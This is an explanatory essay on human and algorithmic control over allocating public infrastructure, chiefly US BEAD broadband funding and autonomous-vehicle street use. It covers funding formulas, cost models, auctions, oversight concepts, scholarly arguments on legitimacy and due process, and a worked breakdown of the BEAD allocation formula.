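# Human and algorithmic control over the allocation of broadband and other public infrastructure

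## Allocation algorithms and the ways people can control them

No government has the money to run fibre to every house at once, and no city has kerb space for every driver who wants to stop, so somebody has to decide who gets what. Governments now make many of these decisions using formulas, cost models, bidding rules and software. In the United States, no single official decides whether a rural house gets a fibre line, a satellite receiver or nothing.

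Several choices determine whether federal money pays for broadband at a house, and the homeowner makes none of them. Congress set a formula that divides the money among the states. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a national map of the homes and businesses where a company could install service, along with the service that companies report offering at each. A house that the map lists as already served is ineligible unless someone successfully challenges the entry. Internet providers bid to serve eligible houses, and they price their bids with cost models, which are programs that estimate the cost of building and running a network in a given area. A state office ranks the bids under federal rules and picks winners. A federal agency then approves the state's plan or sends it back, and each winning company decides whether to sign a contract.

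### Rural broadband and driverless cars

The money in this example comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to fund broadband where it is missing. At $42.45 billion, it is the largest single federal investment in broadband infrastructure to date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the programme and must approve each state's plan. The 56 states and territories choose the companies that build the networks. Priority goes to unserved locations, which NTIA's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers Version 23* (2026) defines as those that the federal map shows without reliable service of at least 25 megabits per second down and 3 up, with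 a delay of at most 100 milliseconds. Eligibility therefore depends on the map's record of a location, which may not match the service available there.

By January 2025 NTIA had approved the final BEAD plans of Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada. In June 2025, under the second Trump administration, it withdrew those approvals, and the new rules in its *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) ended the programme's preference for fibre. Every state had to run another round of bidding. NTIA approved the last of the new plans, Illinois's, in August 2026. *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend* (Neenan, 2026), published by the trade outlet Broadband Breakfast, lists totals of 3.79 million locations and $18.19 billion, with 63 per cent of the locations on fibre and 22 per cent on satellite. That is about $4,800 a location. Some states have begun building.

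Roughly $21 billion of BEAD funding remains. NTIA's *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026) presented that sum as a saving for taxpayers, while lawmakers, including some Republicans, pressed the agency to let states use it. In September 2026 NTIA partly conceded and announced another round for homes that earlier rounds had missed, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Some of these homes had lost their promised service when a company defaulted under another programme, and StateScoop adds that providers had wrongly reported others as served. *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reports that states received provisional lists in early November and have about three months to hear challenges, in a process lasting nine months overall.

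On 23 November, SpaceX offered to give up about $738 million in BEAD grants and still serve the homes those grants covered (Neenan, 2026, *SpaceX Declines BEAD Winnings, Wants to Serve Locations at No Cost*). In *Starlink Walks Away from BEAD* (POTs and PANs, 2026), the consultant Doug Dawson, a harsh critic of the deal, explained the terms for households. If the state signs, the household gets a free receiver but pays for shipping and installation. The home cannot receive other federal grants until ten years after BEAD's building period ends, unless SpaceX hands the location back or breaks the agreement.

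The other main case is city streets. Companies run fleets of autonomous vehicles, which are cars driven by software, as taxis in several cities. The software allocates rides, road space and kerb space by determining which customer a car collects, which street it takes and where it stops to let the passenger out. This differs from broadband in two ways. First, NTIA had months to consider a state's plan, but a car has to brake or swerve within a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve the move beforehand. A person at a distance may still give guidance to a stopped car, an arrangement known as remote assistance. Second, the software belongs to a private company, so a city that dislikes the results cannot rewrite the code and has to use street rules, negotiation and any permits the law lets it issue.

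### From formulas to agents

An allocation algorithm is a fixed procedure, from a simple formula to a machine-learning model, that decides or recommends who gets a scarce public resource. A formula turns a few counts into shares, so anyone who has the counts can repeat the calculation. For example, NTIA used each state's number of unserved locations to calculate a large part of that state's BEAD funding.

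A cost model is harder to check because it contains assumptions about the future. It combines distances, terrain, labour prices and expected customers into an estimated cost per location. A small change in one assumption, such as the share of households that will subscribe, can change the forecast for an area from profit to loss. Bauer (2025), writing for a research centre at Michigan State University, thought the June 2025 rules gave bidders contradictory incentives, and advised states to consider independent evaluations of the modelling behind bidders' offers.

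In an auction, the bidders set the price. Subsidies are awarded by reverse auction, in which companies compete to ask for the least money. The weakness is that a company can bid low and then fail to deliver. In the FCC's Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, an earlier programme that used a reverse auction, roughly a third of the winning providers eventually defaulted, according to Clark in *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*. BEAD's bidding rounds are similar. They put cost to the programme first and consider other merits, such as speed of construction, only among bids within 15 per cent of the cheapest, according to JSI's *NTIA Issues Major BEAD Program Restructuring Policy Notice*, a consultancy's summary.

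An optimiser searches for the best combination of choices. BEAD calls for one, at least in principle, because its rules favour the set of projects with the lowest overall cost. The National Law Review points out that this set may not include the cheapest offer for a given home. For example, suppose three houses need service. One company asks $9,000 for all three, another asks $1,500 for the first house alone, and another asks $8,000 for the remaining two. Splitting the work would cost $9,500, so the $9,000 bid wins. The public then pays an average of $3,000 per house, although one company had offered to connect the first for $1,500. A clerk can easily compare three bids, but Michigan's first round drew 392 applications, which can combine in 2³⁹² ways, a number with 119 digits. Nearly all of those combinations are useless because they overlap or leave homes out, but an official still needs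 software or a rule of thumb to find a good one, and a rule of thumb may miss the best.

Most public broadband allocation uses only formulas, cost models, auctions and optimisers. Machine-learning models differ from these because a program fits their rules to past examples, instead of a person writing them line by line. A state could train one to flag coverage reports that are probably false. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) mentions predictive policing platforms, which are closer to outright allocation because they determine where patrols go.

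A language-model agent is a program built around a model that reads and writes text, with tools that let it look up records, run calculations and send messages. For such systems, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. In a grant office, estimating that a bidder will default is a prediction, advising staff to rank the bidder lower is a recommendation, striking the bidder off is a decision, and sending the rejection letter is execution. An agent with the right permissions can do all four in one run, so the office has to decide beforehand where the agent stops and waits for a person.

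Questions of control arise with fixed rules as well as with machine learning. A fixed rule contains choices that somebody made, and changing them changes which technology some homes are assigned. Between Illinois's draft and its approved plan, Clark reports, fibre locations fell from more than 117,000 to 97,000 and fixed wireless locations more than doubled. Satellite locations fell by more than half, after new federal maps showed that many homes already had service or that the old data had misclassified them. The plan changed because NTIA had sent it back for more savings and the data had changed, not because of machine learning. Ordinary software can also do serious harm when officials trust it. HIIG's *AI under supervision* (2024), from a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes the British Post Office scandal, in which finance software wrongly accused post office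 managers of embezzlement and courts convicted more than 900 people.

Learning systems add two difficulties, opacity and change over time. A resident can check a formula by hand, but even the engineers who trained a large model may be unable to say why it ranked one village above another. HIIG points out that a supervisor who does not understand a system cannot intervene well, and that people wronged by a decision struggle to prove in court that it was unlawful. When a company retrains its model, the same application may score differently although nobody decided to treat it differently. New data can also change the output of a fixed formula, as the satellite awards showed, but then an official can usually find the record that changed.

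### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

People can control an allocation algorithm in three ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. NTIA's review of state plans worked this way. Illinois could not move to contracts until the agency approved its plan, which the agency kept returning because, its head Arielle Roth said, it "just didn't meet the mark". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a traffic control room operator may let software time the signals but take over a junction after a crash. A human over the loop sets the goals and limits and checks overall results. A city council does this if it caps the average delay to buses and reviews the figures every quarter without checking individual signal changes.

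Definitions of "human in the loop" vary. HIIG includes anyone who takes part in an automated process to improve or monitor it, even people who clean the training data. Cleaning data is important, but the people who do it cannot stop a particular award, and that power matters most to a household waiting on a grant.

A person's formal role in a decision does not determine how much influence they have over it. Engin and colleagues classify arrangements by where agency lies. In government *through* algorithms, people keep the authority and software carries out bounded tasks, such as applying tax rules to standard returns. In government *with* algorithms, people and software work as partners, as when a planning platform models the effects of a policy and human planners deliberate over them. In government *by* algorithms, the system makes much of the decision, and people often review its recommendations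 instead of working out their own, as they once did. The remaining category, government *of* algorithms, covers rules about the relationship itself, such as Canada's requirement that agencies assess the impact of automated decisions. An official who signs 400 awards in an afternoon is formally in the loop, but in practice the office may have moved to government by algorithm.

Three more terms apply when the algorithm's result is wrong or someone thinks it is. An override occurs when a person replaces the result with a different one, as when a state official awards a valley to a fibre company although the scoring ranked a satellite bid first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong, as when a reviewer leaves a house marked "served" despite a series of failed speed tests. Contestability is the ability of those affected to challenge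 a decision and have it changed. The law behind BEAD provides a form of this by requiring each state to hear and resolve challenges to a location's eligibility before it awards money.

### Who can hold the control

Legislators have the least direct control. Congress wrote the BEAD formula and told states to favour networks that "easily scale speeds over time", but left others to interpret that phrase. NTIA's 2022 rules treated only end-to-end fibre as meeting the standard. Its 2025 rules, issued under the same statutory wording, accepted any technology that could satisfy the speed, delay and scaling tests. For a remote house, the agency's interpretation probably mattered as much as anything in the bidding.

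The same revision reduced the role of local governments. NTIA removed its more detailed requirements for local consultation, saying they had delayed the plans. It let a state meet the legal requirement by certifying that it had followed the public comment rules and received any plans its local governments submitted. Local governments can still bring challenges, as can nonprofit organisations and internet providers, but the Congressional Research Service does not list residents among those the law allows to do so. A family whose house the state wrongly treats as served therefore needs one of these groups to bring a challenge for it, though the FCC separately accepts corrections to its map from individuals.

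Firms that sell maps, cost models or scoring software have less visible control, because their assumptions affect the result before any official sees it. HIIG found that companies in the credit business guard their decision criteria as trade secrets. If a state buys a cost model whose workings are similarly secret, it may be unable to tell whether a high estimate reflects hilly terrain or the model's settings.

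Operating companies can refuse to take part. SpaceX told state broadband offices in January 2026 that participation could become "untenable" without exemptions. It objected to financial monitoring designed for construction projects and to paying for a replacement provider wherever it defaulted, which it said could cost tens of times its grant. NTIA at first held SpaceX to the ordinary rules, and the company signed contracts with several states. By November the agency had drafted a separate model contract that kept performance tests but dropped the financial terms. Two state officials told Neenan that the directive had surprised the states. States may decline the contract, but they must then find another company at a cost "comparable" to SpaceX's. Dawson puts that cost at around $1,000 a home in most cases, and doubts that states can realistically refuse to sign unless they first reach a deal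 with Amazon's satellite service.

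## The arguments for human control and for automatic allocation

Defenders of human control mostly accept that software should do some of the work, and defenders of automation still want officials to choose its goals. They disagree about how far people must be able to follow and change the process that turns an official's goal, such as connecting the most homes for the money, into a list of winners.

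### Legitimacy and answerability

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), gives a detailed argument from legitimacy. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He does not mean that machines seize power. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
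2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever a shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know why the company does this, but they cannot find anything until the software plots a route. Danaher thinks this is too little understanding for government, because the state can force people to accept its decisions. Citizens should be able to examine the factors behind a decision, though they need not follow every line of code. They cannot examine those factors if they are told only that a program "finds likely tax evaders".

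One reply is that governments could use only algorithms that people can understand. Danaher accepts this in principle but expects it to be very hard, because companies and agencies keep code secret, engineers often cannot explain what a trained model does, and new programs are built on top of older ones. The reply is stronger for broadband than he allows, because anyone can use BEAD's published funding formula to check the allocations, whereas nobody can check a committee's private discussion this way. Danaher's worry applies far more to a model trained on past grants than to a published formula.

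Danaher also doubts that human review would solve the problem. A reviewer cannot check a model that nobody can interpret. If only experts can interpret it, the public has to trust them, and he regards rule by experts as another threat to legitimacy. He admits that citizens already defer to experts on many public decisions. Few rural households could ever have audited a cost model, whoever ran it, so automation does harm only to the extent that it widens the existing gap between experts and the public. He does not want governments to block algorithms altogether, since they can bring benefits such as catching tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss.

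A related argument is that whoever spends public money should have to explain the choice and face consequences if it was a bad one. Software can do neither, so a person must be responsible. In *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins, a privacy engineer at Google, describes how legislators control agencies through regular inspections and public complaints, backed by sanctions and a duty to give reasons. An official who expects a hostile hearing may act more carefully, but an algorithm has no such incentive, and the staff who run it may be unable to explain its results. McCubbins therefore wants governments to standardise the computer systems around their algorithms, so that inspectors do not face a custom-built system each time.

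Coglianese and Lehr reply in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that officials remain in control because they choose the objective function, the quantity the program maximizes or minimizes. Officials can also reject the results or switch the program off. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Coglianese even suggests that algorithms might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than the present system.

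Coglianese and Lehr compare an algorithm to the thermometer that a food regulator uses when deciding how to store fish. The comparison works well for a program that measures the distance from a house to the nearest fibre line, but less well for one that ranks bids, because ranking requires a judgement about what matters. Coglianese and Lehr partly recognise this. Many learning programs let their designers set a number for how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another, and Coglianese and Lehr ask who should have the power to set it. They warn that a junior analyst may do so without seeing the consequences, while the senior official who answers to the public does not understand the choice. An official can therefore answer for an algorithm only if they know about the choices inside it.

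### Due process

American law is meant to give people notice and a hearing when an agency's decision puts their rights at stake, and to let the public comment before an agency makes a general rule. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that automated systems bypass both protections. Programmers often change a rule when they translate it into code, so they make new policy without public comment. The program then applies that policy to individuals, who may never learn what it was. Citron concludes that automated decisions need new safeguards.

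Her main example is Colorado's public benefits system. The software asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and it apparently broke the law by imposing income and asset limits on breast cancer patients. Hearings could not reliably catch such errors because the system kept no record of the rules it had applied and hearing officers tend to assume that a computer is right.

Expert testimony could expose a fault in the code, but courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit. If an expert charges $40,000 to examine the code and the claimant has lost $2,000, the expense looks hard to justify for that claim alone. But if the same fault cost 500 people $2,000 each, $1 million is at stake. Citron wants courts to count the future errors that a correction would prevent.

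Defenders of automation can reply that better design would fix most of this, and Citron largely agrees. She proposes that systems record every rule they apply, that agencies train hearing officers about automation bias, and that officers explain in writing why they relied on a computer's result. She also wants vendors to publish their code, with exceptions for some security systems. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, think that careful design could even make decisions easier to challenge. They would require agencies to keep old versions of a system so that they can reproduce a disputed decision, and would let a claimant raise any legally relevant fact, even if the program ignores it. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), go further and argue that agencies should adopt a tool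 only when it strengthens the foundations of their legitimacy, which would presumably rule out a tool that only saved money.

The due process argument is probably weaker for broadband than for welfare, because American due process protects rights and entitlements that people already have. A patient who loses Medicaid is in a stronger position than a household hoping for a first fibre line. Replacing software with officials would not help that household much either, because residents would still be unable to bring their own BEAD challenges.

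### Local knowledge and cases nobody foresaw

*The Smart Enough City* uses a story from the political scientist James C. Scott to warn cities that try to optimise themselves with data. Around 1800, German officials cleared mixed forests and planted uniform rows of trees to produce more timber. Yields rose sharply, but after one or two generations of trees, roughly a century, production fell severely and some forests died, because the officials had removed the plants and animals that kept the soil fertile.

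The argument for local control is that distant planners can measure only a few things, and a plan that maximises those may destroy something they did not measure. Residents often know what the planners missed, so they should have a say. For example, they may know that a broadband line fails whenever it rains, even though the federal map lists their homes as served.

Such history is hard to use against algorithms, because people made these plans. The book's other main example is Brasília, whose planners separated housing from work and allotted 25 square metres of green space to each resident. Residents invented a word for the misery of living there, and most of the population ended up in illegal settlements on the edge of the city. A remote official can evidently ignore local knowledge as thoroughly as a program can. A local official might use that knowledge well, or might steer a contract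 to a friend. The history supports giving residents a way to correct the data and dispute the goal, whether a person or a program does the ranking. The German forests looked like a success for decades, so a two-year test of kerb software could miss a slow harm.

The case for human judgement is that a conventional program settles in advance what will happen for a given set of facts, but its designers cannot list every fact that might matter, so someone must have the power to depart from its result. Suppose a flood destroys the only road into a valley after bidding has closed. The scoring rules do not cover floods, but an official can call the bidders and ask whether they can still build. Citron would bar software from making any decision in which people are allowed to raise circumstances that its designers could not anticipate.

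Officials who can make exceptions for emergencies such as floods can also use that power to favour friends. To address this, Citron proposes that the software list the relevant factors and require the official to enter reasons and the weight given to each. Coglianese and Lehr largely accept that large decisions need judgement. They expect the most important regulatory choices to be difficult to automate because nobody can express all the values involved in a formula.

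Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. That seems a better reason to have a person decide a child custody case than to have one choose between two fibre bids.

### Consistency, speed and favouritism

One argument for automatic allocation is that a program should treat people more equally than officials do. Government should treat like cases alike, and a fixed program gives the same answer to the same inputs, while officials tire, forget and hold prejudices. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), an essay by Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai in The Regulatory Review, adds that human working memory can handle only a handful of variables at a time.

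A program also repeats its mistakes consistently, so a coding error affects every applicant the faulty code applies to, whereas an official who misreads a rule affects only their own cases. A program will also treat two identical houses differently if a company has falsely reported serving one of them. Citron accepts automation where consistency matters more than discretion. Parts of broadband funding fit that description, such as checking whether a connection meets a minimum speed of 25 megabits per second.

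Software can process files faster than people can, which matters because delay does harm. Coglianese and Lai give the example of the US tax agency, which estimated in early 2022 that it still had as many as 35 million returns from 2021 to process and planned to hire up to 10,000 people to deal with them. Faster ranking software would have helped BEAD less, because it could not have prevented the extra bidding round of 2025.

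Human checking also takes some of the time and money that automation saves. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) shows how to calculate when checking is worthwhile. Let *a* be the probability that the algorithm decides correctly, *r* the value of a correct decision and *p* the loss from a wrong one. Without checking, the average decision is worth *ar* − (1 − *a*)*p*. If people check a share *k* of decisions and correct every error they find, they add (*r* + *p*)(1 − *a*)*k* to that average, so checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than this amount.

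Suppose that a correct decision about a home's eligibility is worth $1,000, a wrong one costs $4,000 and the algorithm is right 99 per cent of the time. Correcting an error is then worth $5,000, so checking every home gains an average of $50 per home, which doesn't justify a check that costs $80. If bad map data reduces accuracy to 90 per cent, the same check gains $500. The essay recommends always keeping some human checks because people can notice such a sudden drop in accuracy and raise the alarm. The calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, but Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people often cannot do the oversight that governments ask of them.

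Coglianese and Lehr also argue that using an algorithm should leave fewer openings for lobbying and favours. Courts distrust laws that hand public power to private parties because those parties have interests of their own. An algorithm has no such interests and optimises for whatever goal officials specify.

Lobbyists can still press for a different goal, different data or a different contract. For example, NTIA drafted a separate BEAD contract for SpaceX, which required no tampering with a scoring program. A vendor's cost model may also contain assumptions that officials never chose, which violates Coglianese and Lehr's condition that government sets the goal. A published formula does make some favours harder to obtain. A company that wants to change it must change it for every applicant, in view of its rivals, whereas a private request to an official may leave no record.

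Officials' prejudice can benefit some groups, much as favouritism does. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that privileged majorities may prefer human officials to automated profiling because they expect the officials' biases to spare them. Danaher does not endorse the suggestion, since programmers can build the same biases into code, but he thinks careful designers might reduce these biases, which would make automation fairer as well as faster.

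### Human officials as the standard of comparison

Many criticisms of algorithms also apply to the officials they would replace. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) mainly argues that some procedure has to make each public decision, and that human procedures are also opaque, biased and prone to error. It concludes that officials should adopt an algorithm if it would do better than the existing process, even if it is imperfect.

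Coglianese and Lai argue that officials should use an algorithm only if they can state its goal precisely and have relevant, current data. Officials should then test whether it improves on present practice. The goal can be hard to state. In BEAD, for example, NTIA changed its reading of the law's technology standard in 2025, so ranking software that did well in a test under the old reading could have failed under the new one.

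Evidence that people decide badly does not show that software would do better. The Regulatory Review essay mentions one researcher's estimate that about half of all organisational decisions fail. That figure cannot show how many would have succeeded with an algorithm, because some decisions fail for reasons no decision-maker could have known. Solove and Matsumi object more broadly that arguments from human weakness overlook how complex both human and machine decisions are. An agency can still compare people with algorithms, but these objections mean it has to do so separately for each task.

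*The right to human decision* (2026) reports that governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of a right to have a human decide one's case. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers the possible justifications for such a right and finds each of them inadequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He suggests that people should instead insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

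This argument is persuasive when everyone agrees on what a good decision is. The owner of a house without service gains nothing from a human reviewer who is more likely than software to wrongly mark it "served". People are less likely to agree when two towns have good claims and there is money for only one. The losing town may want an official to hear its case and explain the choice, and an accuracy score would not measure that.

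### When control is real

Because a formal role may carry little real influence, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for real control. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires that its results always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands the system well enough to answer for it. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, but the paper also applies it to driverless cars.

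Suppose a city wants its bus lanes clear, and a taxi company's software stops cars in them whenever the kerb is full. The software fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to the city's reasons. If it keeps the lanes clear but nobody at the company or the city understands how it chooses stops, it fails the tracing condition. Neither condition requires a person to approve each stop, so automatic traffic signals could satisfy both. An office where one official signs 400 awards in an afternoon might fail both, even though a person approves each one.

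In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. He cites research showing that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control of a self-driving car and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately, which is far too long in most emergencies. Border guards in the European Union have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. People in these roles may still be legally liable, and their involvement can exempt a decision from the rules for fully automated decisions.

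The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with little control over a technology takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A grants clerk could take the blame for approving a satellite award for a house surrounded by tall trees, even if the vendor's software had assumed a clear view of the sky. Adding a powerless reviewer can therefore make the vendor less accountable, because investigators may blame the reviewer without examining the vendor's role.

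The urban scholar Federico Cugurullo extends the worry to whole cities. *How Autonomous Should Cities Be?* (Ionescu, 2024) quotes his warning: "As the autonomy of AI grows, ours decreases". Cugurullo contrasts smart cities, which use data to manage services, with a newer "AI urbanism" in which AI systems also explain events and help to govern. His warning is doubtful as a general law, because a council that automates signal timing within limits it has set may gain time to debate bus routes.

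Staffing figures make the warning more plausible, because a government that has dismissed the people who know the work will struggle to take it back from an automated system. Citron reports that Florida cut the workforce of its benefits department by 43 per cent after automating, and that Texas expected to cut 60 per cent of the workers who decide eligibility.

### What people say they prefer

Public opinion bears on legitimacy, but survey answers depend heavily on the information respondents receive. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2022) asked consumers whether they would want a human or an algorithm to determine an outcome that affected them, in scenarios with different stakes. They also examined how preferences changed when one of the two was more accurate, faster or cheaper, or used private personal information.

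Those variations help to separate people who choose a human because they expect fewer mistakes from people who have other reasons. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes people who prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally perform better, and others who prefer humans without clear evidence either way. Someone who chooses a human when told nothing about accuracy may switch after learning that the human makes twice as many mistakes. If they don't switch, they probably want something other than accuracy, such as a chance to be heard. Coglianese and Lehr accept that this matters, because citizens tend to see government as more legitimate when it shows understanding and empathy.

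Asking people about their own outcome also differs from asking them how to divide public money. The same respondent might want a sympathetic human for their own appeal and a strict formula for everyone else's. A survey on broadband would need to specify the decision, the error rates and who could appeal.

### What evidence can settle

Many of the claims on both sides can be tested. An agency could measure whether software clears a backlog, whether its explanations help residents win valid challenges, or whether officials catch its errors. The agency could also test connections at a sample of homes and compare the results with decisions by software and by staff.

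Suppose that, in the same sample, software wrongly excludes 20 homes that lack service and wrongly funds 60 that have it, while officials wrongly exclude 40 and wrongly fund 10. The officials make fewer mistakes, 50 against 80. But if excluding a home is five times as bad as funding one unnecessarily, the software does less harm, with a score of 160 (20 × 5 + 60) against 210 for the officials (40 × 5 + 10). The two do equal harm if a wrongful exclusion is 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary grant. Inspectors can count the errors, but how heavily to weigh an exclusion depends on how much the public should spend to avoid leaving a household without service.

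Danaher's premise that people must be able to take part in public decisions also rests on values. A person who accepts it may prefer a slower or less accurate process that residents can understand and influence. Tests can measure how many fewer homes that process would serve, but someone else could accept the same figures and still choose the software.

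## Who sets the allocation formula

Congress set the formula for comparing states' needs under BEAD before the FCC had published the map that would supply the counts. The formula, in the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, is short and requires only simple arithmetic. The difficult part is the term "high-cost area", which Congress defined only in part and left NTIA to finish defining.

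### The formula at work

Each state first receives $100 million. The District of Columbia and Puerto Rico count as states, and the four smaller territories split another $100 million equally. Ten per cent of the programme's funding, or $4.245 billion, is then divided according to each state's share of the country's unserved locations in high-cost areas, and the rest according to its share of all unserved locations. Each state receives these amounts in addition to its initial $100 million.

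To find "the rest", subtract the $4.245 billion and the minimum payments, which total $5.3 billion. The law also lets NTIA use up to 2 per cent of the programme, or $849 million, for administration. (The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General put the actual figure at about $810 million in July 2024, after some transfers to other programmes.) Taking the full 2 per cent leaves $32,056 million. In millions of dollars, a state's grant is then

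grant = 100 + 4,245 × (h ÷ H) + 32,056 × (u ÷ U)

where *h* is the state's number of unserved locations in high-cost areas, *H* is the national total of such locations, and *u* and *U* are the same counts for all unserved locations.

A hypothetical state with 2 per cent of the country's unserved locations and 4 per cent of its unserved locations in high-cost areas would receive about $911 million: $100 million, plus $169.8 million for its high-cost share and $641.1 million for its share of all unserved locations. If its high-cost share were also 2 per cent, it would receive $826 million. Each percentage point of the overall share is worth about $321 million, seven and a half times the $42.45 million for a point of the high-cost share.

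The actual grants ranged from $3.3 billion for Texas to $27.1 million for the US Virgin Islands, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NTIA Announces Allocations for $42 Billion in BEAD Funding* (2023). The fixed minimum was 3 per cent of the Texas grant and 92 per cent of the Virgin Islands' grant. The minimum distributes more money than the high-cost part does, though it is easy to overlook because it needs no data. It strongly favours places with few unserved homes. The minimum alone gives a state $10,000 per unserved home if it has 10,000 such homes, but $250 if it has 400,000.

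Because the other two parts depend on shares, one state's gain is a loss for the others. Suppose the country has 8 million unserved homes and one state has 160,000 of them. If that state finds 10,000 more, its share rises from 2 to 2.12 per cent and it gains about $39 million, or $3,900 for each home it found, while the other states together lose the same amount. NTIA took its counts from the version of the FCC's map released in May 2023, according to *White House and NTIA Announce BEAD Funding Allocations* (2023), so errors in that version changed how much money states received. The Benton Institute's *Headlines Daily Digest* (2023) reported that Michigan received $141 million more than one analyst had estimated, after two wireless companies' coverage claims shrank.

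### What Congress fixed and what NTIA chose

Congress fixed the three parts and their sizes, and it left out "underserved" homes, whose connections are too fast to count as unserved but slower than 100 megabits per second down and 20 up. States can spend BEAD money on these homes, but the homes don't increase a state's grant. A state with many of them therefore gets less than its building costs would suggest.

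Congress also required NTIA to reallocate any money a state fails to use by the deadline. That money goes to other states with approved plans, based on their shares of all unserved locations and without the high-cost part of the formula. It is less clear whether this rule covers the roughly $21 billion that remains, because a state whose plan cost less under new federal rules has not obviously "failed" to use its money.

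Under the law, an area is high-cost if at least 80 per cent of its locations are unserved and building there costs more than the average for unserved areas nationwide. The cost must account for factors such as remoteness, low population density, terrain and poverty. Congress did not specify how big an area is or how to measure the cost, and told NTIA to decide in consultation with the FCC.

NTIA's *BEAD Allocation Methodology* explains that the agency used the census block group as the area, an existing unit that roughly matches the size of a typical fibre project. The size of the unit affects which homes pass the 80 per cent test. If a block group has 400 locations and 300 are unserved, the unserved share is 75 per cent, so the area fails and none of the 300 homes count as high-cost. If the same block group were split into two halves of 200, with 190 unserved homes in one and 110 in the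 other, the first half would be 95 per cent unserved and would pass. Its 190 unserved homes could then count as high-cost if building there cost enough.

The analyst in the Benton digest noted that few areas pass the 80 per cent test. They thought this was unfair to high-cost states such as Nebraska, Iowa and the Dakotas, but found it hard to blame NTIA for following the law's clear direction. That is mostly right, but NTIA deserves a little blame, because testing smaller areas would probably have allowed more pockets of unserved homes to qualify.

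NTIA measured cost as the net present value over the life of the network, which includes future payments as well as construction but counts a dollar next year as worth slightly less than a dollar now. Suppose one area costs $6,000 a home to build and $100 a year to run, and another costs $5,000 to build and $300 a year to run. Over 20 years, with a discount of 5 per cent a year, the first costs about $7,250 and the second about $8,740, so the area that costs more to build is cheaper overall. Lifetime cost seems the better measure, because a company that cannot afford the upkeep will eventually abandon the network, but calculating it requires more guesses about the future.

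NTIA also counted the money that customers would pay, which offsets part of the cost, so population density and poverty affect the calculation. A thinly populated area has fewer customers to share the expense, and in a poor area a company takes longer to recover its money, if it ever does. Two villages with the same soil and distances can therefore have different "costs" because one is poorer. NTIA had good reason to do this, since Congress listed poverty as a factor, but the result measures how unattractive an area is to a business as much as how hard it is to dig there.

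NTIA took another programme into account when it decided how to weigh poverty. The same list of high-cost areas was also meant to determine which households could get an enhanced benefit of $75 a month from the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal subsidy for internet bills. That subsidy ran out of money in 2024, but the list still affects construction funding, because BEAD projects in high-cost areas are exempt from the rule that at least 25 per cent of the funding come from elsewhere. The exemption is worth $2 million on an $8 million project.

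Finally, the model assumed fibre to every location. NTIA defended this as an "apples-to-apples" comparison that kept the projections conservative, and the assumption matched the agency's preference for fibre in 2023. Many homes are now due to get satellite service instead. Terrain affects the cost of digging trenches for fibre but has little effect on the cost of a satellite receiver, so a model that mixed technologies would probably have shown smaller cost differences between areas. NTIA dropped its preference for fibre in 2025, after it had divided the money.

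### The missing revenue records

The Commerce Department's inspector general announced an audit of whether NTIA had properly allocated the BEAD money (Scott, 2024, *Audit of NTIA's Allocation of BEAD Funds*). According to Keith (2026), in *NTIA Failed to Keep Key Records Behind $42B BEAD Allocations, Audit Finds*, the auditors reported on 27 October 2026 that NTIA had distributed the funds properly but had not kept the original documentation for average revenue per user, a figure in the high-cost calculation, and had not fully documented its decisions. The audit does not specify whether these lapses occurred under the Biden or the Trump administration.

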